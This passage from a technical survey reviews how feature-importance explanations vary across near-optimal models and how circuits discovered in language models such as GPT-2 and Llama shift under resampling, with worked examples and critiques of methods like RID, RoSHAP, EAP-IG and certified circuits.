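Whether these other models matter depends on the question. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes model auditing, which examines one trained model, from scientific inquiry, which uses models to learn about the process that produced the data. If a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's debts, that remains the reason even if an equally accurate model would have rejected it because of her income. Variation across models therefore doesn't make the audit's answer less certain. But for an economist who wants to know whether debts or income predict repayment, the same variation means that the data are not enough to answer the question.

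Suppose genes A and B are active in the same patients, so that measurements of B nearly copy those of A. Both have variance 1, and a health outcome equals A. Three linear models predict the outcome about equally well. One uses only A, one uses only B, and one takes half of each. We measure a gene's permutation importance as the rise in mean squared error after shuffling its values. This rise is 2*w*² for a gene that the model multiplies by a weight *w*.

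| Model | Importance of A | Importance of B | Importance of the pair, shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Half of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.83 | 2 |

Someone auditing the first model can report an importance of 2 for gene A with no model uncertainty. A biologist can conclude only that each gene's importance is between 0 and 2, but can be sure that the pair matters. Such pairs also appear in larger problems. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collected 1,000 near-optimal models for an artificial dataset with 1,000 features, allowing ten features per model. Features 599 and 600 received similar importance scores and seemed nearly interchangeable.

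### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

The range of a feature's importance across the models in a Rashomon set can change drastically when the data change a little. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from one dataset of 124 observations and found the Rashomon set of each. The sets contained from about ten to over ten thousand models. In one sample, a variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models didn't rely on it, but in another it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model did.

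Their Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID) combines the two sources of variation. It draws many bootstrap samples, finds every near-optimal model for each, and computes the importance of feature *j* in each of those models. For any value *k*, it then takes the share of models in which the importance is at most *k* and averages this share over the samples:

RID*ⱼ*(*k*) = E[ |{*f* ∈ *R* : φ*ⱼ*(*f*, *D*) ≤ *k*}| / |*R*| ].

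Here *D* is a bootstrap sample, *R* is its Rashomon set, and φ*ⱼ*(*f*, *D*) is the importance of feature *j* in model *f*. From the resulting distribution, we can compute an average, an interval, or the probability 1 − RID*ⱼ*(0) that the importance is above zero.

Suppose we draw three samples in the gene example. All three models are near-optimal in the first sample, the A-only and mixed models in the second, and the mixed model alone in the third. We give each sample a weight of one third and split it equally among the sample's near-optimal models. The A-only model gets 1/9 + 1/6 = 0.28, the B-only model gets 1/9 = 0.11, and the mixed model gets the remaining 0.61. If we ignore small changes in importance between samples, gene A has an importance of 2 with probability 0.28, 0.5 with probability 0.61, and 0 with probability 0.11. The probability of an importance above zero is therefore 89%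 for A and 72% for B.

These percentages are shares of models, so they depend on how many versions of each model we count. If the model class contained ten differently structured models that all relied only on A and made the same predictions, the A-only share in the first sample would rise from 1/3 to 10/12 with no new evidence. As with Ana's and Ben's edges, the separate distributions also don't show how the importance of one gene depends on the other. If we treated the two as independent, we would calculate a 3% chance that neither gene matters, although every model relies on at least one.

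Donnelly and colleagues prove that the estimated RID at any chosen *k* is within *t* of its limit, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

*B* ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2*t*²)

bootstrap samples. For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this gives 738 samples. The guarantee covers only the noise from using a limited number of bootstrap samples.

"The Rashomon Importance Distribution" connects RID to the true process by assuming that if the good models' losses have nearly the same distribution as the true process's losses, then their importance values do too. The paper argues that this is realistic for several model classes, including linear models. The assumption is less plausible when features are highly correlated. If gene B were an exact copy of gene A, a model that used B in place of A would have the same loss as the true process but the wrong importance for both genes.

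### Testing RID on known formulas and HIV data

Donnelly and colleagues tested RID on four artificial problems with known formulas. In one, the label is 1 if the first two variables are equal or the fifth equals 1. RID separated the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones in all four problems, but so did four other methods, three of which used random forests.

The coverage test distinguished the methods better. Donnelly and colleagues built an interval for each of the 28 variables from one training dataset per problem. They then computed each variable's importance in the true formula on 500 new datasets. RID's intervals contained 95% of these values, while each other method's intervals almost always missed the value for at least one variable.

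That 95% doesn't show that RID's 95% intervals are calibrated, because the tested intervals were box-plot whisker ranges, which would contain about 99% of a normal distribution. The test also used only four training datasets, too few to show how often the intervals would succeed if researchers repeated the whole study. In a separate experiment with 50 new datasets per problem, RID was more stable than two methods that use the Rashomon set without bootstrapping. On the noisy problems, the median overlap between intervals from different datasets was 0.69 for RID and below 0.55 for the others.

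Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict whether an infected cell produces a lot of HIV RNA. From 74,031 cells they took a balanced sample of 14,614, kept the 100 variables that best predicted the outcome on their own, and used sparse decision trees as the model class. After 738 bootstrap samples, the gene LINC00486 ranked first, with a 78.4% probability that its importance was above zero. No earlier work had linked it to HIV, though it can activate a protein complex that regulates HIV. RID also highlighted three genes with known connections to the virus.

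Donnelly and colleagues present this as strong evidence that good models need LINC00486. But they also report that the range of its importance included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples, so in nearly every sample at least one good tree did not rely on it. The gene therefore isn't necessary for good predictions, though it is a reasonable candidate for a laboratory test, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars per donor. The cells came from only two donors, and resampling the cells doesn't show how much the result would vary with other people.

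RID needs a complete list of near-optimal models, which in 2023 was available only for decision trees, linear models and their generalisations. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* proposes a sampler that accepts any reference model and loss function and returns a small set of good models with diverse attributions. The set can help show how far importance can vary. But because the sampler selects for diversity, the share of its models that rely on a gene doesn't estimate the probability in RID.

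### Conformal explanation intervals

Marx and colleagues instead assume that some model in the chosen class describes the true process, and they build intervals for that model's explanation. Their method borrows from conformal prediction, which puts intervals around predictions by measuring errors on examples with known answers. Nobody knows the true explanation of a real dataset, so they simulate datasets for which they know it.

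The method first trains a model on the real data and computes its explanation. It then draws, say, 100 "true" models from a prior distribution. For each one, it uses the drawn model to generate new labels for the real inputs, trains a fresh model on the relabeled data, and records the gap between the two models' explanations. The 95% interval is the original explanation plus or minus the 96th smallest of the 100 gaps.

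Marx and colleagues tested this on linear models with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They drew 100 true models and generated 100 data points from each. The comparison included three other kinds of interval:

- The naive interval uses the spread of explanations from repeatedly refitted models.
- The Bayesian interval uses exact draws from the posterior.
- The frequentist interval includes the explanation of every model whose loss is close enough to the minimum, with a margin from learning theory.

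| Interval | Coverage (%) | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 50.7 | 0.25 |
| Bayesian | 95.0 | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96.0 | 1.05 |
| Frequentist | 100.0 | 3.93 |

The naive intervals were about a quarter as wide as the Bayesian ones and did not contain the true value half the time. In a related example where only one of the two correlated features mattered, the refitted models consistently underestimated its importance.

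The conformal and Bayesian intervals both depend on the prior. When the true weights were centred on 1 but the prior was centred on 0, Bayesian coverage fell to 75.1% and conformal coverage rose to 98.7%. However, the conformal guarantee holds only on average over models drawn from the assumed prior. A realistic prior is hard to choose for neural networks because their individual weights have no obvious meaning.

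The conformal interval's width also doesn't depend on the real labels, because the simulations use only the real inputs. If the real labels were especially uninformative, the interval would move but wouldn't widen. A Bayesian posterior can widen in that case, which makes it preferable when exact sampling is possible.

On a dataset about cars' fuel consumption, the conformal intervals showed that engine displacement, horsepower and weight all had high importance with little uncertainty. On a protein dataset, it was hard to tell which features mattered more than others.

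### Ranking features only where all good models agree

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, avoid choosing weights for the models. They rank one feature above another only if every model in the Rashomon set does so, and otherwise treat the two as incomparable. The result is a partial order, which may rank only some pairs of features.

Suppose the three models in the gene example also use two unrelated genes, C with an importance of 4.5 and D with 0.32 in every model. C ranks above the other genes in all three models, so it also ranks above them in the partial order. Genes A and B are incomparable because A ranks higher in the A-only model and B ranks higher in the B-only model. D is also incomparable with both. Its importance is well below their average of 0.83, but it ranks above A in the model that doesn't use A and above B in the model that doesn't use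 B.

Any ranking based on an average over these models will agree with every comparison in the partial order. A biologist can therefore act on the claim that C outranks A without defending a particular way of weighting the models. However, one unusual model can remove a comparison that holds in thousands of others. Loosening the loss threshold can only remove comparisons, so the result depends on where we set it. Agreement within a single dataset's Rashomon set also doesn't guarantee agreement after redrawing the data, since the size of the set can change a thousandfold.

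A single-model rank test could verify that gene A outranks gene B in the A-only model, but the two would still be incomparable across the Rashomon set.

### Retraining noise and sampling noise in SHAP

Disagreement between two explanations may come from the model, the explainer or both. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the two sources in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They retrained models with different random seeds while holding the explainer's setting fixed, then held a trained model fixed and changed the explainer's seed. Their explainers replaced missing features with values from a background sample, usually of 100 rows.

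Changing the model generally caused more disagreement than changing the explainer on the two smaller datasets (392 and 988 rows), and less on the two larger ones (about 45,000 rows each). This makes sense because more training data should make the trained models more alike but doesn't help an explainer that still uses only 100 background rows. A user with a large dataset may therefore gain most from a larger background sample, while a user with a few hundred patients may need to examine several models.

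Hwang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP five times per input on a transformer adapted for tabular data. On Give Me Some Credit, one of the large datasets, the highest-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. Selecting the background rows more carefully reduced this to 32.0%. On the two small datasets, the feature that ranked first on average kept first place in 96–97% of runs.

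A commonly used distance between score vectors did not detect this instability. The share of comparisons above its reference level rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. Small changes in the scores can reorder features that are nearly tied, which may explain why the rankings changed so much more. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations sometimes varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

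Making the explainer more consistent can also change what it measures. Replacing the background rows with a few cluster averages greatly reduced the variation between runs, but the explainer was then estimating Shapley values for a different background population. For a decision tree on the same dataset, the top three features differed from those of the full-background explanation by more than the reference level in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random background rows.

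The experiment's split between sources is approximate because the software's seed didn't control all of KernelSHAP's random sampling. The experiment also explored only part of the Rashomon set because it retrained just one kind of model with new seeds.

### RoSHAP and gene rankings

*RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies repeated refitting to a leukaemia dataset with 72 samples and 7,129 gene measurements. Models trained on three different splits of the data all classified their test samples perfectly, but their top three genes differed substantially.

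RoSHAP draws bootstrap samples, refits the model on each, and adds up the absolute SHAP scores of every feature on the samples left out. This gives a distribution for each feature, which RoSHAP then condenses into one number:

RoSHAP = (1 − *P*₀) × *m*²/*s*.

*P*₀ is the probability that the feature's total is zero, *m* is the median of the nonzero totals, and *s* is their standard deviation. For genes whose totals are never zero, a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 give a score of 50, while a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 6 give a score of 24. The steadier gene ranks first despite its lower median. A laboratory may want this ranking, but a weak, steady gene and a strong, erratic one can get the same score, so the distribution is worth printing beside it.

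In a simulation with 600 observations and 1,000 features, ten of which were real signals, RoSHAP placed eight of the signals in its top 12, whether it used 1,000 bootstrap runs or ten. A single SHAP run gave zero importance to the strongest signal. Xiang and colleagues write that this run placed four signals in its top 12, though their table lists five. The simulation compares RoSHAP with single runs, not with a plain average over the same refits, so the improvement may come mostly from refitting rather than from the formula.

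On the leukaemia data, 500 bootstrap runs gave clearer results than the individual splits. Most genes ranked below eighth contributed little or nothing. Xiang and colleagues propose a normal approximation to save computation, but it didn't hold here because a few patients could dominate a gene's total, so they estimated the distributions directly.

RoSHAP's spread covers changes in the data but not other good models for the same data. Xiang and colleagues leave randomness in the model to future work. Leaving out other good models matters most when features are near-copies, such as genes A and B. If a training algorithm always breaks ties in favour of the first column, every refit will select A, and A will look important and stable. RID would also count the good models that use B.

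### Trees, linear models and disagreement between classes

Even a complete Rashomon set of decision trees leaves out linear models and neural networks. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared SHAP rankings on inputs where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models' top three features differed by at least one.

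Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions. A tree can learn that education matters more for people with long experience, while a linear model without an interaction term must give education the same weight for everyone. The study presents a controlled experiment as stronger evidence: XGBoost models trained with different seeds agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37. However, XGBoost's default settings involve no random subsampling, so changing the seed normally produces the same model, which would agree perfectly with the original.

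Part of the gap may also come from the choice of explainers. Thackshanaramana used an exact method for trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. When LIME explained both kinds of model on five of the datasets, the difference in average correlation was 0.08, compared with 0.26 in the main experiment. Thackshanaramana suggests that LIME's linear fits hide differences between the models. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether LIME hid a real difference or the original explainers exaggerated it.

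The most practical result is a reliability score for each input, which is the average rank correlation between every pair of models. To test it, Thackshanaramana computed the score from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed with them. Agreement was 89.2% for inputs with scores above 0.7 and 34.1% for those below 0.5. A bank that trains several candidate models could use this score to flag explanations that depend heavily on which model it chooses.

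These percentages probably overstate how well the score would work elsewhere, because Thackshanaramana chose the thresholds using the same datasets. Four of the five models were tree-based, so a high score may partly reflect similar training methods. Like the tests of EU-GNN and CXPlain, this one measures discrimination, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that another model has an 80% chance of agreeing.

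### When an average describes no model

Pooled importance scores may not describe any of the models. In the gene example, the average importance of 0.83 is wrong for all three. This problem rules out pooling for an audit. Thackshanaramana gives the example of a defendant whom two models both classify as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age. The defendant needs to know which reason applied in the model that the court used, and averaging the two models' scores would hide it.

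In scientific uses, the models are only a means of learning what the data support, so the biologist has no particular interest in the A-only model. An importance of 2 for gene A, computed from a single model, could be correct, but nothing in the data would distinguish that model from the one that gives 0. The spread across models is a reason to test both genes. The average alone wouldn't be enough, since the true values in this example are 2 and 0, so a scientific report should include the distribution, or at least the range.

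This reply depends on having measured the right variables. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) use credit data to show the problem in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*. When the share of an applicant's accounts that carry a balance was the only feature available, its importance interval excluded zero. After they added more features, the interval included zero, but an external risk estimate stayed important. A researcher with only the first feature could have examined every good model and still reached the wrong conclusion.

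The UNIVERSE method widens the Rashomon set to allow for missing variables. The user has to supply an upper limit on how badly the observed features could predict the outcome if the missing variables stayed at any fixed value. The method adds a margin for limited data and reports the lowest and highest importance in the enlarged set. With 1,000 data points, a loss between 0 and 1, and at most 10,000 good models, a 95% guarantee for the set requires raising the loss threshold by 0.078. The user's limit can matter even more, and the user can't check it against the observed data.

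Marx and colleagues add that explaining the true data-generating process generally doesn't establish causation. Gene A could predict the disease perfectly because the disease switches the gene on. The biologist would have to alter the gene in the laboratory to find out whether it causes the disease.

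## Edges inside language models: how stable are discovered circuits?

Researchers can easily change any signal inside a language model and see how the output changes. They use such experiments to find circuits, which are small sets of internal components and connections that carry out a particular behaviour. A discovered circuit is usually a plain list of connections, and the list can change a great deal when researchers repeat the search on slightly different prompts.

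### Edges and patching

A language model such as GPT-2 is a transformer, a stack of layers that each contain attention heads and an MLP block. Attention heads move information between words, and the MLP block processes the information at each word separately. Every component reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. An edge connects two components if the later one can read what the earlier one wrote. The smallest version of GPT-2, GPT-2 small, has 32,491 edges.

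Patching measures an edge's effect by swapping in a signal from another prompt. Take the prompt "Ana and Ben went to the park, and Ben gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Ana". In a corrupted version, Carl gives the ball, so the prompt no longer indicates which of the other two receives it. Patching then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record its preference for the right answer, such as the raw score of "Ana" minus that of "Ben".
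2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the signal on every edge.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the signal on one edge with the saved one.

The edge's effect is the preference in the third run minus the preference in the first. If the preference falls from 3.0 to 2.4, the effect is −0.6.

Patching edges one at a time gives each edge's exact effect for a pair of prompts, but it is slow. Méloux and colleagues count two runs per edge and prompt, or 65 million runs for GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every edge's effect at once. It multiplies the change in each edge's signal by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to that signal. The estimate is accurate only if the output changes linearly with the signal. EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients, reduces the error by averaging the gradient over several points between the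 two prompts.

Researchers get a circuit by averaging each edge's score over many prompts, ranking the edges by the size of the average, and keeping those above a cut-off. An edge that barely passes then looks the same as one that passes easily. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) avoids the cut-off with a "soft circuit", which keeps a number for every edge, though each number is still a point estimate.

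### Learned masks and their discarded probabilities

Other methods learn a random mask over the edges, as PGExplainer does for graphs. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) applies one of these methods, DiscoGP, to speech models. DiscoGP gives each edge a number *l* and draws its mask value from the same smooth approximation of a coin flip as PGExplainer, so σ(*l*) is the edge's inclusion probability. Training adjusts these numbers so that the kept part of the model reproduces the full model's answers, the removed part does no better than guessing, and few edges remain. DiscoGP also learns a mask over the model's individual weights.

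The method produces an inclusion probability for every edge, but Wei and colleagues report only accuracies and the shares of edges and weights kept. For example, a circuit in the speech model HuBERT classified speech sounds as voiced or unvoiced with 96.9% accuracy, using 0.8% of the edges and 1.7% of the weights. The full model, with a newly trained output layer, had 94.1% accuracy.

Publishing the probabilities would show which edges were borderline, but they would still have the weaknesses of other learned masks. For example, a size penalty lowers them regardless of the evidence. Searching for a good mask is also a form of training, so it can assemble a working circuit that the original model never used. In a control experiment, Wei and colleagues learned masks over a network with random weights, and accuracy on the same task reached 86.5%.

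### One hundred resamples of the same prompts

Méloux and colleagues made the most systematic study of how much circuits vary. As before, an edge's importance is its mean effect over a population of prompts,

μₑ = E[*S*(*e*, *x*, *x*′)],

where *S* is the patching effect of edge *e*, *x* is the original prompt and *x*′ the corrupted one.

The three tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), which is the task in the Ana and Ben example; subject–verb agreement, which requires a singular or plural verb to match the subject; and Greater-Than, which requires a year that comes after the one in the prompt. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B, and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions.

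They first computed exact effects in GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than, to separate real variation between prompts from approximation error. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation made the scores noisier relative to their size. EAP also tended to underestimate the effects, which using more prompts wouldn't correct.

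Even so, an average over 100 independent prompts would have a standard error of only about 5% of the mean for exact effects, or 10% for an EAP score whose standard deviation equals its mean. Either is precise enough to distinguish a strong edge from a negligible one. But if many edges have averages within a few percent of the cut-off, a small change in the data can change which of them are included in the circuit.

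Méloux and colleagues measured circuit stability by drawing 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset, finding a circuit for each sample with EAP-IG, and computing the Jaccard index between every pair of circuits. They also drew new datasets from a generator and paraphrased the prompts. The table shows the average overlap.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
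| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small is less impressive because that circuit usually had only one edge. When circuits are small, a single edge can also change the index a lot. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the minimum of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable.

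They suggest that the higher overlap for new datasets and paraphrases means the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording. The comparison may not support this, because a bootstrap sample and a new dataset of the same size should move an average by about the same amount. Something else probably differed between the experiments. The circuits' error rates differed too. On IOI, Llama's circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap experiment but on only 15% with new datasets. Differences in the size of the datasets or the circuits could explain the gaps in both overlap and error rate.

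The error rates also limit what we can conclude from the low overlaps. For subject–verb agreement, Llama's bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 80% of inputs. These circuits left out much of what the model was doing, and a larger, more accurate circuit might have been more stable.

The researcher's choices had an even larger effect. On IOI in Llama, seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and type of patch gave circuits of between 5 and 448 edges. Their error rates were all between 59% and 77%, so accuracy was little help in choosing among them. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise, the edges that mattered also depended on how much noise they added.

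### An edge selected in 62 of 100 resamples

An edge's selection frequency is the share of bootstrap resamples whose circuit includes it. If an edge appears in 62 of 100 resamples, the standard error of this frequency is √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 0.05, so with unlimited resamples of the same data, the frequency would probably be between 0.52 and 0.72.

The value 0.62 measures how stably the procedure selects the edge, not the probability that the model uses it. Suppose the edge's average effect is 0.203 in size, with a standard error of 0.010, and the cut-off is fixed at 0.200. The average is 0.3 standard errors above the cut-off, so about 62% of resamples will include the edge. But it is also about 20 standard errors above zero, so we can be almost certain that the edge has an effect.

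| Cut-off | Standard error | Expected selection frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.010 | 99% |
| 0.20 | 0.010 | 62% |
| 0.22 | 0.010 | 4% |
| 0.20 | 0.005 | 73% |

The model and the edge's average effect are the same in every row. Moving the cut-off by a tenth can make the edge look certain or nearly irrelevant. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error and brings the frequency closer to 100%. Drawing more resamples would only make the 62% estimate more precise.

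An edge that appears in the circuit in 100% of resamples may still not matter, because EAP may overestimate its effect every time. Frequencies also don't show which edges can substitute for each other, and averaging GNNExplainer's masks had the same problem.

Researchers can also measure how often edges appear by changing the method instead of the data. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small while varying the data and several settings at once. Of the 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit and 94 appeared in at least 30% of circuits. They report seven edges in more than 80% of circuits, though their table lists only four. These frequencies depend on which settings they included and how often they used each.

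*CIRCUS* (2026) takes a similar approach with 25 configurations. All 25 circuits shared 625 edges, or 2.5% of the total. The rank correlation between how often an edge appeared and how much removing it affected the output was only 0.29, so frequency was a poor substitute for measuring the effect.

### Certified Circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) bases a guarantee on how often each edge is selected. The method deletes each prompt with probability *p*, runs an ordinary circuit-finding algorithm on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies an edge as part of the circuit if the edge appears in more than a chosen share τ of the runs, such as 95%, and as outside the circuit if the edge is absent from more than that share. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the edge out. A statistical correction accounts for the error in estimating these shares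 from a limited number of runs.

The guarantee covers changes to the dataset. Suppose someone replaces *r* of the prompts. With probability *p*ʳ, a random deletion removes all the replaced prompts, and the algorithm then sees the same data as before. The changes can therefore alter an edge's inclusion probability by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. An edge that started above τ stays above one half as long as *p*ʳ is at least 1.5 − τ, so the largest number of changes that the guarantee allows is

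*r* = log(1.5 − τ)/log *p*, rounded down.

With τ = 0.95, *r* is 1 when *p* = 0.6 and 59 when *p* = 0.99. The same argument covers added and deleted prompts.

Anani and colleagues prove that any such edits leave the majority vote unchanged, which is weaker than their claim that the certified circuit is provably unchanged. With *p* = 0.6, one edit could lower an edge's inclusion probability from 0.96 to 0.56. Most runs would still include the edge, but it would no longer pass the 0.95 threshold, so repeating the certification would leave it out of the circuit.

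The language experiments used 100 prompts per task. The largest guarantees come from *p* = 0.99, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in 37% of runs. An edge could then pass a 95% threshold only if the algorithm also selected it when given no data. Redrawing the empty samples would avoid this but change the probabilities in the proof. By the same argument, the guarantee would then cover 33 replaced prompts instead of 59.

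Using so few prompts also changes which edges the method selects, because an edge has to matter on almost every prompt to pass. If an edge has a large effect on 40% of prompts and none on the others, a method based on averages may select it, but this one will probably abstain.

The practical results are good, at least for language. The table compares certified circuits with ordinary EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small. All the circuits gave the correct next word on every ordinary test prompt. IOI-Hard uses longer prompts.

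| Task | Edges kept, EAP-IG | Edges kept, certified |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| IOI-Hard | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.0% | 1.0% |

On IOI-Hard prompts with added distractions, the certified circuit was right 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary circuit. Anani and colleagues report the best of nine combinations of *p* and τ for each test, which gives their method some advantage.

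In an image classifier, certified circuits for single object classes averaged 95% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 83% for uncertified circuits. On photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the figures were 94% and 60%, while the full model scored 7%. These results are less impressive than they look because the test for each class used only images from that class, so a circuit that always predicted that class would score 100%.

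Certification also did better than a majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so the strict threshold helped beyond the effect of averaging. With shared calculations, the procedure for one image class took only 2.4 times as long as finding a single circuit.

### Better scores from conductance

Certification filters unstable edges after scoring. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead improve the scores. Their method, CEAP, replaces integrated gradients with conductance. Both divide the path from the corrupted prompt to the original into *K* steps. If *aₖ* is the edge's signal at step *k* and *gₖ* is the gradient there, the scores are

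EAP-IG: [(*a_K* − *a*₀)/*K*] × Σ *gₖ*

CEAP: Σ *gₖ*(*aₖ*₊₁ − *aₖ*).

EAP-IG weights each gradient equally, as if the signal changed at a constant rate, while CEAP weights each gradient by how much the signal changed in that step.

Suppose an edge's signal rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1 in the second. The output rises by 2 per unit of signal up to 0.9 and then stays flat, so it changes by 1.8 in total. EAP estimates 2 or 0, depending on which end it uses for the gradient. EAP-IG gives ½ × (2 + 0) = 1, and more steps wouldn't help. CEAP gives 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8, which is correct.

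If a second edge's signal rises steadily from 0 to 1 and always changes the output by 1.2 per unit, both methods score it 1.2, so EAP-IG ranks it above the first edge and CEAP ranks it below. Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, as the residual stream is, CEAP always ranks the branches by how much patching each would change the output, whereas EAP-IG can get the order wrong.

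To test stability, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, using two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models on the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. CEAP's circuits generally overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and reproduced the full model's behaviour about as well. CEAP takes no more computation, so there is little reason not to use it. But it can't remove the variation between prompts that Méloux and colleagues found in exact effects.

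### Many circuits, one mechanism?

Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task in which the model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to continue it. They built separate datasets from rarer and more common words, which leaves the task unchanged. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time if patching them barely changes the output.

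The table compares overlap between circuits from the same frequency band with overlap between circuits from different bands. The last two columns show the accuracy of circuits found on rarer words when tested on more common words, and the reverse.

| Model | Same band | Different bands | Rare to common | Common to rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
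| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

In Pythia-1.4B, one rare-word circuit and one common-word circuit shared little more than a third of their edges, but two circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped only slightly more. The low overlap between a rare-word circuit and a common-word circuit is therefore not enough to show that the model processes rare words differently. Only 1–2% of the edges found in a single band appeared in all three extractions from that band.

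Makou and colleagues then added each band's own edges to the core that all the circuits shared. These edges improved accuracy on other bands by 81–97% as much as they did on the band they came from, so they were mostly useful everywhere. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the model has several interchangeable routes and that small differences in the data determine which ones ACDC keeps.

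The 20-point gap in the last row is the weakest part of the case. Makou and colleagues attribute it to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. That is plausible, and the gap mostly ran the other way in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, where rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger. They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training six small transformers to follow two different rules. The circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as structure.

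Their result also depends on a strict test of circuits, which keeps only the selected edges. Many studies instead keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. This looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which could hide any difference between circuits.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which studies circuits and is unrelated to the SHAP paper with a similar title, reached a different conclusion for one model and one task. Its circuits overlapped more than random sets of edges of the same size would, but they agreed in function hardly more than by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015). Researchers therefore can't assume, without testing, that different circuits share a mechanism.

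### Or one task, many mechanisms?

Wu and colleagues found that sentence templates can change which circuit a model uses. They computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates formed two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. In one case, they patched a circuit from another prompt to make a plural verb more likely, but a singular verb became more likely instead. They argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

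In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show how averaging can hide this. They mixed addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the model must remember which object is in which box, and used EAP-IG to find one circuit for the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Faithfulness here is the share of the full model's preference for the right answer that the circuit recovers. It can fall below 0 if the circuit does worse than the model with every edge patched.

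| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In the mixed circuit, 15% of the edges came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit and 28% from both. The mixed circuit still appears to succeed on both tasks, so a researcher who assumed the dataset contained one task could have presented it as a single mechanism.

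Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter within each of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. When the task had eight boxes, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

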